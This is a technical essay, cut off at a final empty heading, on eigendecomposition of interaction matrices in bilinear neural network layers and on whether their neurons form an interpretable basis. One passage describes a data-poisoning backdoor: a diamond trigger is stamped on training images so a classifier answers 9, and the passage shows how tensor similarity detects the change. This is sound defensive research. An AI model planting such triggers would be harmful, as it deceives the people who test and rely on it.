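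The case of 90 degrees generalizes the earlier rewriting of x₁x₂ as a squared sum minus a squared difference. If w and v are perpendicular and have length one, then

(w·x)(v·x) = ¼(w·x + v·x)² − ¼(w·x − v·x)²

Suppose that w·x is 1 when an image contains a horizontal stroke and 0 otherwise, and that v·x does the same for a vertical stroke. If only one stroke is present, the two squares contribute ¼ and −¼, which cancel. If both strokes are present, the squares contribute 1 and 0. The neuron therefore responds only to the combination, while each eigenvector also has a nonzero activation for a single stroke. An analyst has to consider the positive and negative eigenvectors together to see that the layer detects a combination.

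The *Bilinear* library uses the same identity to convert a bilinear layer into one whose hidden neurons are all squares. It replaces each pair of rows w_a and v_a with the two filters w_a + v_a and w_a − v_a, which doubles the number of hidden neurons. These filters give the right output whatever the lengths of w_a and v_a, but they are perpendicular only if the lengths are equal. The eigenvectors are always perpendicular because they are built from the unit vectors ŵ and v̂.

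### Several neurons

When several neurons contribute to the output, Q is the sum of their symmetrized matrices, each multiplied by its weight c_a. Each neuron's matrix has rank at most two, and the rank of a sum can't exceed the sum of the ranks. The number of nonzero eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix equals its rank, so if r neurons have a nonzero weight c_a, Q has at most 2r nonzero eigenvalues, with at most r positive and at most r negative.

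Consider a layer with three inputs and two hidden neurons, whose output along u is

4x₁x₂ + x₃²

Neuron 1 computes x₁x₂ and has the weight 4. Neuron 2 computes x₃ times x₃ and has the weight 1. Symmetrization divides the 4 between two entries, so Q has the rows (0, 2, 0), (2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). By the one-neuron formula, x₁x₂ has the eigenvalues ½ and −½, which the weight 4 turns into 2 and −2. Neuron 2 is a plain square and adds a single eigenvalue of 1. The complete decomposition is

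- q_1 = (1, 1, 0)/√2, with λ_1 = 2
- q_2 = (1, −1, 0)/√2, with λ_2 = −2
- q_3 = (0, 0, 1), with λ_3 = 1

For the input (1, 1, 1), the dot product q_1·x is √2, so the activation of q_1 is 2 × 2 = 4. The vector q_2 is perpendicular to this input and has activation 0, and q_3 has activation 1. They add up to 5, which is also what the original formula gives. Other inputs activate the same eigenvectors in different proportions:

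| Input x | q_1 | q_2 | q_3 | Sum | 4x₁x₂ + x₃² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| (1, −1, 1) | 0 | −4 | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 9 | −1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The example is unusually simple because the two neurons depend on different inputs, so each eigenvector of Q is also an eigenvector of one neuron's matrix. When the neurons' weight vectors overlap, the eigenvectors of Q usually mix several neurons.

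The later paper by Pearce and colleagues mistakenly describes the number of eigenvectors, d, as the rank of W and V. In the example, both matrices have rank two, but Q has three eigenvectors, all with nonzero eigenvalues. The June 2024 paper correctly gives the number of eigenvectors as the number of inputs.

In the networks Pearce and colleagues studied, the limit of 2r nonzero eigenvalues has little effect if most neurons contribute. Their 2024 digit classifiers typically had 300 inputs to the bilinear layer and 300 hidden neurons, which would allow 600 nonzero eigenvalues, but each interaction matrix has only 300 eigenvalues in total. Their six-layer TinyStories model had four times as many hidden neurons as inputs. If most of the eigenvalues in such a model are close to zero, the cause must be the values of the trained weights rather than the size of the layer.

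### The procedure and its cost

In code, the method takes only a few lines:

```
input: W, V, P and an output direction u

c = transpose(P) · u                 # one weight per hidden neuron
M = transpose(W) · diag(c) · V       # weighted sum of all w_a v_aᵀ
Q = (M + transpose(M)) / 2           # symmetrize
eigenvalues, eigenvectors = eigh(Q)  # routine for symmetric matrices
sort both by |eigenvalue|, largest first
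```

Here diag(c) is the matrix with the weights c_a on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With d inputs and h hidden neurons, computing M takes about d²h multiplications, and finding the eigenvectors takes a small multiple of d³. For 512 inputs and 2,048 hidden neurons, d²h is about 540 million and d³ about 130 million. An ordinary laptop can do both steps in about a second or less. Both must be repeated for every output direction, so analyzing each token in a 4,096-token vocabulary separately takes 4,096 times as long.

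The decomposition is cheaper when only a few neurons have a nonzero weight c_a. Nakatsukasa (2019), in *The low-rank eigenvalue problem*, describes a shortcut based on the fact that the products FG and GF of two rectangular matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues, provided that both products are square. If r neurons contribute, one can write Q as FG, where the columns of F are the vectors ½c_a w_a and ½c_a v_a, and the rows of G are the matching v_a and w_a. Then GF has only 2r rows and columns. With 20 active neurons and 512 inputs, the eigenvalue problem shrinks from a 512 × 512 matrix to a 40 × 40 one. If z is an eigenvector of GF with a nonzero eigenvalue, then Fz is an eigenvector of Q with the same eigenvalue, which one only has to rescale to length one. (Eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue may also need adjusting to make them perpendicular.)

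For a single neuron with weight 1, GF is the 2 × 2 matrix with rows ½(w·v, |v|²) and ½(|w|², w·v). Alfakih proves the one-neuron formula by finding this matrix's eigenvalues, which are ½(w·v ± |w||v|).

### Biases

Many layers add constants before multiplying. With a bias b_a in the first factor and b′_a in the second, hidden neuron a computes

(w_a·x + b_a)(v_a·x + b′_a) = (w_a·x)(v_a·x) + b′_a(w_a·x) + b_a(v_a·x) + b_a b′_a

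Pearce and colleagues call the three kinds of terms on the right interaction, linear and constant. In an ordinary MLP layer a bias just shifts the input to the activation function. In a bilinear layer, the bias of one factor also multiplies the other factor, which gives the layer a linear response to its inputs. Summed over all neurons with their weights c_a, the output along u is again the inhomogeneous quadratic form xᵀQx + fᵀx + k, where

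f = Σ c_a(b′_a w_a + b_a v_a) and k = Σ c_a b_a b′_a

Berkes and Wiskott kept f separate from Q and searched for the best input. Pearce and colleagues instead absorbed the biases into a larger matrix. They appended a constant 1 to the input x, giving (x, 1), and the biases to the weights w_a and v_a, giving (w_a, b_a) and (v_a, b′_a). The layer then has no separate biases, so the derivation applies as before. The new interaction matrix is Q with an extra row and column, each containing half of f, and k in the corner where they meet.

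The version published at the ICLR conference in 2025 contains a misprint. Pearce and colleagues append the second bias to both W and V, but W should receive the first. For example, a neuron with the factors x₁ + 0 and 0·x₁ + 1 should compute x₁, but with the misprinted formula it computes x₁ + 1. The June 2024 paper gives the correct definition.

The enlarged matrix reproduces the output exactly, but its eigenvectors are harder to interpret. The neuron that computes x₁ has the extended weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). They are perpendicular, so the eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the linear function becomes a difference of squares:

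x₁ = ¼(x₁ + 1)² − ¼(x₁ − 1)²

Both eigenvectors combine the real input with the artificial constant. Removing the constant's entry to display them as input patterns makes the two perpendicular vectors identical. The largest eigenvalue also no longer corresponds to the best input of a given length, because the last entry of the extended input must be 1.

Even the choice of 1 is a convention. One could append a constant 10 and divide the biases by 10 without changing the function, but the decomposition of the same neuron would then be

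x₁ = (x₁ + 10)²/40 − (x₁ − 10)²/40

For x₁ = 1, the activations are 1 and 0 with the first convention and 3.025 and −2.025 with the second. The uniqueness proof does not rule this out, because it compares outputs over all inputs, including extended inputs whose last entry is not the chosen constant. The individual activations therefore mean less when a layer has biases.

For most of their experiments, Pearce and colleagues trained models without biases and found that this did no harm. The exception was a classifier that had to decide whether an image was similar enough to a target image. This decision needs a threshold, which a purely quadratic function can't supply because it has no constant term. Without biases, the classifier relied on quadratic patterns in the training data that did not generalize well. Pearce and colleagues add that training often fails to use biases effectively even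 when the layer has them.

### The sense in which eigenvectors are independent of the input

Pearce and colleagues present the method as one that works from the weights alone. The eigenvectors and eigenvalues do depend only on W, V, P and u, but the activations λ_i(q_i·x)² vary with the input. In the table above, q_1 has the same direction and eigenvalue for all four inputs, but its activations are 4, 0, 1 and 9.

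The effect of a small change in x also varies with x, because the gradient of the output is 2Qx. The second derivative, however, equals 2Q at every point of the input space.

ReLU networks have no fixed matrix of this kind. They are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, and all interactions between inputs come from the boundaries between the linear pieces. *SmoothHess* (2023) measures these interactions by smoothing the network's output with a Gaussian and taking the second derivatives of the result. The analyst has to choose an input and the width of the Gaussian, and both can affect the answer. For a bilinear layer without biases, the same procedure would return 2Q for every input and width.

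The eigenvectors are computed from the weights alone, so the decomposition does not show which ones the model uses in practice. If x₁ and x₂ are equal in every input, for example, the activation of q_2 = (1, −1, 0)/√2 is always zero, even though its eigenvalue is as large in magnitude as that of q_1. Measuring an eigenvector's average contribution requires both λ_i and the average of (q_i·x)² over real inputs.

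In one display of digit eigenvectors, Pearce and colleagues ordered those with positive eigenvalues by average activation on data instead of by eigenvalue. This moved eigenvectors that resemble more complete digits up the order, because they overlap more with real images. The two orderings were still similar, and the eigenvector with the highest average activation often had the largest or second-largest eigenvalue.

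The choice of u can also make the results depend on data. An unembedding direction comes from the model's own weights, but a direction found by a sparse autoencoder depends on the activations the autoencoder was trained on. Its eigenvectors still follow exactly from u and the weights, but a different dataset might have produced a different u.

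## What happens to the hidden neurons

The interaction matrix Q sums the contributions of all the hidden neurons, so Q alone doesn't show what each neuron contributed. Pearce and colleagues consider this an advantage because they see the privileged basis of an ordinary MLP as an obstacle to analysis and say bilinear layers don't have one. But a bilinear layer's hidden neurons do have a privileged basis, even though its inputs and outputs don't.

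### The argument from the tensor

The argument starts from the formula for the bilinear tensor:

B_ojk = Σ_a P_oa W_aj V_ak

The neuron index a disappears in the sum, leaving the input indices j and k and the output index o. We can use any set of axes for the input and output spaces. If we describe the input by new coordinates x′ = Rx, where R is an invertible matrix, then x = R⁻¹x′, and replacing every interaction matrix Q with (R⁻¹)ᵀQR⁻¹ gives the same outputs. For the output, Pearce and colleagues show that the interaction matrices for any set of vectors that spans the output space determine B, even if the vectors overlap. For example, if Q_1 belongs to the output vector (1, 0) and Q_2 to (1, 1), the matrix for (0, 1) is Q_2 − Q_1.

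One can choose new input and output axes for a ReLU layer Pσ(Wx), just as for a bilinear layer, by replacing W with WR⁻¹ and multiplying P by another matrix. But the ReLU layer's neurons stay in the formula, unlike those of a bilinear layer. Its output also has a crease wherever w_a·x = 0, whereas a bilinear layer's output is smooth everywhere. An analyst could locate these creases just by running the ReLU layer.

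Sharkey had given a different reason in 2023, which was that linear transformations do not privilege any basis. This is true of Wx and Vx separately, but the layer then multiplies them entry by entry, and the result depends on the choice of basis.

### Rotating the neurons changes the function

The hidden neurons of a bilinear layer are a privileged basis in the same sense as those of a ReLU layer, because rotating Wx and Vx before multiplying them elementwise, then rotating the product back, can change the result. For example, in a layer with two hidden neurons, suppose an input gives Wx = (1, 0) and Vx = (0, 1). Their elementwise product is (0, 0). Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees counterclockwise gives (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2, whose product is (−½, ½). Rotating this back gives (0, 1/√2) instead of (0, 0). Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues likewise list elementwise multiplication among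 the operations that fix a model's internal axes.

Some changes to the weights do leave the function intact:

- putting the neurons in a different order, which moves the rows of W and V and the columns of P together
- multiplying w_a by a number α and v_a by β, and dividing column a of P by αβ
- exchanging w_a and v_a, for any neuron separately

These changes affect only how the weights represent each neuron. Exchanges alone give a layer with 300 neurons up to 2³⁰⁰ equivalent versions, all of which compute the same 300 products.

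Other changes replace the neurons themselves. For example, two square neurons can replace one product neuron, as shown earlier. The squares of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ differ by 4x₁x₂, and so do the squares of sx₁ + x₂/s and sx₁ − x₂/s for any nonzero number s. The function alone therefore doesn't determine the neurons or how many there are.

Fixing the number of neurons does not always determine them uniquely. Two square neurons that contribute to an output with the same sign can be mixed into a different pair with the same combined contribution, just as Berkes and Wiskott mixed the filters of unit 4. Anyone who studies a single output direction faces this ambiguity, because the output along that direction depends only on the weighted sum of the neurons.

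### Decompositions shared by all outputs

The argument for treating neurons as meaningful units is that every output uses the same ones. If p_a is column a of P, the tensor B is a sum of h terms, one per neuron, each built from the three vectors p_a, w_a and v_a. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues identify this sum as a canonical polyadic (CP) decomposition. A matrix usually has many decompositions of this kind, but the decomposition of a three-index tensor is often essentially unique, meaning that only the order and scaling of its terms can change.

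Kruskal's theorem gives a sufficient condition for uniqueness, which *Tensor Methods for Language Models* states for any number of indices. For three indices it becomes

k_P + k_W + k_V ≥ 2h + 2

Here k_W is the largest number k such that every set of k of the vectors w_a is linearly independent, and k_V and k_P are defined the same way for the vectors v_a and p_a. None of the three can exceed h or the number of entries in its vectors.

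The theorem assumes that we know B, however, and the layer's function determines only the symmetrized version of B. This gap can make neurons ambiguous even when Kruskal's condition holds. Consider a layer whose two neurons, x₁² and x₂², are also its two outputs. All three k-values are 2, and their sum is 6, exactly what the theorem requires. No other pair of terms gives the same B. But a layer with the neurons

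n₁ = (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) and n₂ = (x₁ + 2x₂)(x₁ − 2x₂)

computes the same outputs, since x₁² = (4n₁ − n₂)/3 and x₂² = (n₁ − n₂)/3. Its B is different, but symmetrization removes the difference.

The theorem cannot be applied to the symmetrized tensor for product neurons. Each neuron contributes two terms, one with w_a before v_a and one with the order reversed. Both terms contain p_a, so two of the output vectors are parallel and the k-value of the output vectors drops to 1. The condition for 2h terms then can't hold for a layer of any size.

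A block term decomposition fits the problem better. It generalizes the CP decomposition by allowing each term to contain a matrix of higher rank, such as the symmetric rank-two matrix of a product neuron. A simple condition for uniqueness is that the 2h vectors w_1, v_1, …, w_h, v_h are linearly independent, and so are the h columns of P. Because the columns of P are independent, each neuron has an output direction to which only it contributes. The matrices of any other h-neuron layer that computes the same function must therefore be linear combinations of the original neurons' matrices. Because the w and v vectors are independent, a combination of m of the original matrices has rank 2m. A single neuron's matrix has rank at most two, so each new neuron's matrix must be a multiple of an original one.

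This condition requires at least twice as many inputs as neurons. That requirement is usually unnecessary when there are many inputs, because few quadratic forms are products of two linear functions. With 300 inputs, a quadratic form has 45,150 coefficients, but 599 numbers are enough to specify a product. The combinations of 300 neurons are therefore unlikely to include any further products. A theorem of algebraic geometry, the generalized trisecant lemma, confirms this for almost all choices of weights, provided the columns of P are still linearly independent.

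Trained weights may be among the exceptions. If two neurons share a factor, as (w·x)(v·x) and (w·x)(z·x) do, every linear combination of them is also a product of two linear functions of x, so many other pairs of neurons could replace them.

The table compares these conditions with the sizes of four layers. Pearce and colleagues trained the digit classifier and a one-layer TinyStories model. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a classifier for photographed house numbers and a network that adds two numbers modulo 113. "Possible" means the layer is large enough to meet Kruskal's condition if its weight vectors are sufficiently independent.

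| Layer | Inputs | Neurons | Outputs | Kruskal's condition | Inputs at least twice the neurons | Outputs at least equal to neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 300 | 300 | 300 | Possible | No | Yes |
| House-number classifier | 128 | 256 | 128 | No | No | No |
| Remainder network | 226 | 64 | 113 | Possible | Yes | Yes |
| TinyStories model | 1,024 | 3,072 | 1,024 | No | No | No |

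The digit classifier passes the last test only if we count all 300 outputs of its bilinear layer, rather than just the scores for the ten digits.

The remainder network's dimensions allow its weight vectors to be linearly independent, but training may make them dependent. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues found that the weights gradually come to follow waves of particular Fourier frequencies across the possible input numbers. Each frequency provides only four independent input vectors, a sine and a cosine for each of the two numbers, so the 128 weight vectors can be linearly independent only if they use at least 32 of the 56 available frequencies.

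The TinyStories model has several times more neurons than inputs, as is typical of language models, and none of the conditions covers it. Its neurons could still be unique, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If the model had more weights than its symmetrized tensor has coefficients, many different sets of neurons would have to give the same function. But W, V and P contain about 9.4 million weights, while the tensor has about 537 million coefficients. These counts are consistent with the neurons being unique but don't prove it.

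### Neurons and eigenvectors compared

A layer has one set of neurons for all its outputs, and their weight vectors can point in any directions. Eigenvectors are perpendicular, and each output direction has its own set. Take a layer with the neurons x₁² and (x₁ + x₂)², whose weight vectors point at 0 and 45 degrees. Let the first output be their sum and the second output be the second neuron minus the first:

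| | Function | Directions of the eigenvectors | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| First output | 2x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂² | 32° and 122° | 2.62 and 0.38 |
| Second output | 2x₁x₂ + x₂² | 58° and 148° | 1.62 and −0.62 |

None of the four eigenvectors matches a neuron, and the two outputs share no eigenvector, so the eigenvectors don't show that both outputs use the same two squares. If the neurons had been squares along perpendicular directions, those directions would have been eigenvectors for both outputs.

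A large model has far fewer neurons than eigenvectors to examine. The TinyStories model in the table has 3,072 neurons, but analyzing the unembedding direction of each of its 4,096 vocabulary tokens separately would produce about 4.2 million eigenvectors. Pearce and colleagues also warn that, because eigenvectors must be perpendicular, one feature may be split among several of them.

The eigenvectors depend only on the function the layer computes, not on which neurons compute it. Describing a neuron also takes two vectors, and other neurons may largely cancel its contribution to an output. The eigendecomposition already accounts for this cancellation.

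### Comparing functions instead of neurons

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used this independence from the neurons to build a measure of how alike two models are, which they call tensor similarity. For bilinear layers, its simplest version is the cosine of the angle between the two symmetrized tensors, treated as long lists of numbers. The calculation doesn't require the tensors themselves. If the second layer has the vectors p′_b, w′_b and v′_b, the dot product of the two tensors is

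½ Σ_a Σ_b (p_a·p′_b)[(w_a·w′_b)(v_a·v′_b) + (w_a·v′_b)(v_a·w′_b)]

Dividing by the lengths of both tensors gives a number between −1 and 1. It equals 1 exactly when one layer's function is a positive multiple of the other's. Exchanging w_a and v_a has no effect, because the bracket pairs the vectors in both orders.

Comparing the weights directly can be misleading because neurons with different weights can compute the same function. A neuron with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) computes x₁x₂, and so does a neuron with w = (0, 1) and v = (1, 0). Concatenating each neuron's weights gives (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which have a cosine similarity of 0 even though the neurons' tensor similarity is 1.

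For their experiments, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used a version that averages the dot product of the two models' outputs over Gaussian inputs. For single outputs with the interaction matrices Q and Q′, this average is

2 tr(QQ′) + tr(Q) tr(Q′)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This version also ignores how the neurons express the function, and no one has to sample any inputs, because the formula gives the average exactly.

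In one experiment they planted a backdoor in the house-number classifier. They stamped a small black diamond on 10 percent of the training images and labeled those images as 9. The classifier learned to answer 9 for 96 percent of stamped images, while its accuracy on clean test images was 81 percent, so ordinary testing gave no sign of the attack. They then compared saved copies of the model from before and after the backdoor. For each measure, they took the average similarity within the two groups and subtracted the average similarity between them, so a higher number means a clearer separation:

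| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity of the weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, all outputs | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for digit 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on stamped images | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity detected the change without any images and showed which output it affected. Comparing outputs on stamped images separated the groups better, but that requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity needs a copy of the model from before the attack, and a low score does not identify the trigger. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say their experiments demonstrate detecting changes more thoroughly than tracing them to particular components.

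### Evidence that neurons are readable

When Pearce and colleagues proposed their method, many researchers believed that neurons were hard to interpret, in which case losing them would matter little. Several studies from 2026 challenge that belief. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a feature basis as sparse autoencoders.

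In October, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that a network's own neurons are its readable building blocks. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of poles had one main job, another 7 percent had two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 percent could not yet be explained. Cammarata calls the thesis a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how broadly one defines a single job and how many weak activations one counts.

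The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in more detail. Most of the model's neurons had either a single role or one role that mattered far more than the others. Given only a written description of a neuron, a second model was 95 percent accurate at distinguishing passages that activated the neuron from random text.

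In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel, but it adds the same token, "John", in both cases because the tool is called John the Ripper.

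Even if each neuron is readable, a model may use too many at once for a person to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured, for 23 open models, how many neurons must stay active per token to limit the increase in prediction error to 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the required share of neurons fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This study has not yet tested the 90 percent estimate.

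The Qwen and Llama models in these studies use SwiGLU layers, so the findings may not carry over to bilinear ones. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) point out in *GLUScope* that the two factors of a gated neuron have four possible sign combinations, which in some cases serve quite different functions. In a SwiGLU neuron, the Swish function keeps the gate close to zero when its input is strongly negative, so two of the four combinations usually produce only weak activations. A bilinear neuron has no such gate, so two strongly negative factors give the same large positive product as two strongly positive ones. A single pole can therefore more easily serve unrelated functions.

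## Choosing the output direction

For a chosen output direction u, the eigenvectors of the interaction matrix Q show which input patterns raise or lower the layer's output along u. A different u usually gives different eigenvectors, which is why *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* calls Q a "task-specific interaction operator". Since 2024, researchers have taken u from the unembedding matrix, sparse autoencoders, classifiers trained to detect a concept, and the layer's own weights.

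### How the eigenvectors depend on u

The neuron weights c_a = (Pᵀu)_a are linear in u, so Q is too. If u₁ and u₂ have the matrices Q₁ and Q₂, the matrix for αu₁ + βu₂ is αQ₁ + βQ₂. Doubling u therefore doubles every eigenvalue and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. Replacing u with −u reverses the sign of every eigenvalue, so the pattern that raised the output most now lowers it most.

Adding two different directions is more complicated. The earlier layer's output was 4x₁x₂ + x₃² along one direction, which we call u₁. We now add a third hidden neuron, x₁², and a second output direction, u₂, along which the output is 3x₁². The eigenvectors in the table are not scaled to length one.

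| Direction | Output | Eigenvectors | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 4x₁x₂ + x₃² | (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | 2, −2, 1 |
| −u₁ | −4x₁x₂ − x₃² | (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | −2, 2, −1 |
| u₂ | 3x₁² | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | 3, 0, 0 |
| u₁ + u₂ | 3x₁² + 4x₁x₂ + x₃² | (2, 1, 0), (1, −2, 0), (0, 0, 1) | 4, −1, 1 |

The outputs along u₁ and u₂ add up to the output along u₁ + u₂, but the eigenvectors (2, 1, 0) and (1, −2, 0) for u₁ + u₂ are not eigenvectors for either u₁ or u₂. The largest eigenvalues for the two separate directions add up to 2 + 3 = 5, while the largest eigenvalue for u₁ + u₂ is 4. It would be 5 only if the same unit-length input maximized the output along both u₁ and u₂, but the two maximizing inputs are 45 degrees apart.

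Two interaction matrices share a full set of eigenvectors exactly when they commute, meaning that Q₁Q₂ = Q₂Q₁. One half of this is easy to see: if q is an eigenvector of both, with eigenvalues λ and μ, then both products multiply q by λμ. For the other half, suppose that the matrices commute and that Q₁q = λq. Then

Q₁(Q₂q) = Q₂(Q₁q) = λ(Q₂q)

so Q₁ multiplies Q₂q by λ, just as it does q. Unless λ is a repeated eigenvalue, Q₂q must be a multiple of q, which makes q an eigenvector of Q₂ too. (If λ is repeated, one can still choose a shared set within its eigenspace.) In the example, the entry in row 2 and column 1 is 6 for Q₁Q₂ and 0 for Q₂Q₁, so the matrices do not commute.

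Without the third neuron, every output of this layer would have the form αx₁x₂ + βx₃², and the eigenvectors for u₁ would also be eigenvectors for every other output direction. A trained layer would be very unlikely to have this property by chance, because a symmetric matrix with 300 rows has 45,150 free entries, but only its 300 eigenvalues can vary once its eigenvectors are fixed. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, point out that the important eigenvectors for different output directions may overlap. They suggest measuring the angles between them but did not do so.

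### Unembedding directions and their differences

For a shallow classifier, the unembedding directions are the obvious choice. The digit classifiers of Pearce and colleagues consist of an embedding matrix, one bilinear layer and an unembedding matrix, so the score for digit k is exactly xᵀQ_k x, where Q_k is the interaction matrix for that digit's unembedding direction u_k. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) describes the method this way, with one interaction matrix for each class.

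The classifier turns its scores s_k into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Adding the same number t to every score multiplies the softmax numerator and denominator by exp(t), which cancels. The probabilities therefore depend only on differences between scores, and s_k − s_j is the logarithm of p_k/p_j. The direction u_k − u_j, whose matrix is Q_k − Q_j, shows what raises the score of class k relative to class j. In a task with two classes, this is the only direction that affects the probabilities. Pearce and colleagues used True minus False for a task with those two answers.

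The model's predictions also do not fully determine the eigenvectors for a single unembedding direction. Suppose u₁ and u₂ in the table are the unembedding directions of two classes. Adding u₂ to both adds 3x₁² to both scores, so the probabilities stay the same for every input. But the top eigenvector for the first class changes from (1, 1, 0) to (2, 1, 0). The difference u₁ − u₂ and its eigenvectors do not change. When Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compare two models one class at a time, their measure has the same ambiguity, because it compares scores rather than probabilities.

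With more than two classes, subtracting the average of all the unembedding directions from each one removes the ambiguity. This correction is probably small for the digit classifiers. Pearce and colleagues trained them with weight decay, which favors small weights, and the unembedding directions are smallest overall when their average is zero.

In language models the common part matters more. Pearce and colleagues found this when they looked for what makes their one-layer TinyStories model predict the token "swim", using the unembedding direction of "swim" as u. They interpreted each eigenvector by reading the passages that activated it most, and several responded to grammar. The second positive eigenvector was active after "love to", where almost any verb could follow, and the second negative one was active in the middle of the contraction "let's", where a verb can't come next.

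They then subtracted the average unembedding direction of nine other verbs: run, climb, eat, see, smell, walk, fly, sit and sleep. The output along the new direction is the score of "swim" minus the average score of the nine, so anything that raises all ten scores equally cancels out. The remaining eigenvectors were more closely related to swimming. One positive eigenvector responded to sentences about aquatic animals, and one negative eigenvector responded to water that people don't usually swim in, such as rain, puddles and baths.

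The subtraction did not remove all of the grammatical signal. The top positive eigenvector still responded to "love to", although only in stories set at a pool or near water. It also responded to people putting on clothes, where "swim" could begin the word "swimsuit". Pearce and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they judged the improvement by reading examples. Predicting "swim" also requires predicting that a verb comes next, so an analyst who wants to study how the model does this should not subtract other verbs.

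There is a further complication in a transformer, which adds the layer's output to the layer's input before passing the result on. In the one-layer TinyStories model, which has no normalization, the score of a token is therefore

u·x + xᵀQx

The eigenvectors describe only the second term. This may explain why the strongest negative eigenvector for "swim" was active when the story already contained words related to swimming, making "swim" less likely where one would expect it. Other tokens had similar eigenvectors. Pearce and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that simple associations between words already raise the score through the first term, and that the bilinear layer cancels these crude predictions in favor of more specific ones.

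### Sparse autoencoder features

In a deeper model, the unembedding directions are less useful for the early and middle layers, because later layers process their outputs before the model computes any scores. Pearce and colleagues instead used features from a sparse autoencoder trained on the bilinear layer's outputs.

Each SAE feature has two directions. The encoder direction e determines how active the feature is. The SAE computes the dot product e·y with the layer's output y, then sets small or negative results to zero. The decoder direction f is what the SAE adds to its reconstruction of y when the feature is active. An analyst who wants to know which inputs activate a feature should take u = e, because xᵀQx then equals e·y.

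The decoder direction would give a different result because features overlap. Suppose two features have decoder directions f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and only the second is present, so y = (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of y with f₁ is 0.6, even though the first feature is absent. An encoder can correct for the overlap. With e₁ = (1, −0.75), the dot product is 0 when y = f₂ and 1 when y = f₁. If we used f₁ as the output direction, the eigenvectors of the resulting interaction matrix would partly describe inputs that produce the second feature. An SAE with far more features than dimensions can't cancel every overlap this way, which is one reason it also sets small results to zero. Pearce and colleagues started training their SAEs with identical encoder and decoder directions, so any difference between the two arose during training.

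Decoder directions are the right choice on the input side. If a second SAE describes the layer's input as a sum of features with strengths z_a and decoder directions f_a, then the activation of output feature c, before the SAE sets anything to zero, is approximately

Σ_a Σ_b z_a z_b (f_aᵀ Q_c f_b)

where Q_c is the interaction matrix for the encoder direction of feature c. The number in brackets is the weight of one pair of input features. The formula is approximate because the SAE does not reconstruct the input perfectly. It also leaves out how features compete. These SAEs keep only a fixed number of features for each token, so a feature can drop out because others are stronger, and Q_c contains no information about the others.

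Using SAE features as output directions brings back the dependence on data that the eigendecomposition was supposed to avoid. Findings about the eigenvectors of these features also partly reflect the SAE itself, including how long it was trained. When Pearce and colleagues trained SAEs on the same layer for longer, a few eigenvectors approximated the features much better, although the SAEs' reconstruction error hardly changed.

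### Directions from a concept probe

An analyst can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a chosen concept from a network's activations, and use its weight vector as the output direction u. Oozeer and colleagues tried this on an agent they had trained to find cheese in a maze. They trained the probe to detect cheese at one position, using 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 with no cheese. The probe was about 99 percent accurate at the outputs of the network's main blocks.

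The agent's bilinear layers were convolutional, meaning that they apply the same weights at every position of an image. Such a layer produces several numbers, called channels, for each position. The probe had a separate weight for every channel at every position, whereas u can have only one weight per channel. Oozeer and colleagues therefore arranged the probe's weights in a matrix A, with one row per channel and one column per position, and computed its singular value decomposition (SVD). The SVD writes any matrix as

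A = Σ σ_i r_i s_iᵀ

where the vectors r_i have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and so are the vectors s_i. The singular values σ_i are never negative and give the size of each term. Here each r_i is a combination of channels and can serve as an output direction.

The largest term accounted for 30 percent of the variance in the probe's weights, and 16 terms were needed to reach 90 percent. Fully explaining how the layer produces what the probe detects would therefore require about 16 output directions, each with its own set of eigenvectors. For the largest term, Oozeer and colleagues found that the top positive eigenvector responded to many patterns in the maze, most strongly to the cheese, and that the top negative eigenvector suppressed the other patterns.

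They also compared the probe direction with individual channels. The probe direction had many nonzero eigenvalues and each channel had only two, which they took as a sign that the channels are not an informative basis. But their layer has no matrix P after the multiplication, so each channel is a single hidden neuron, which can't have more than two nonzero eigenvalues. The comparison is therefore not evidence about what the network learned.

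### Directions from the layer's own weights

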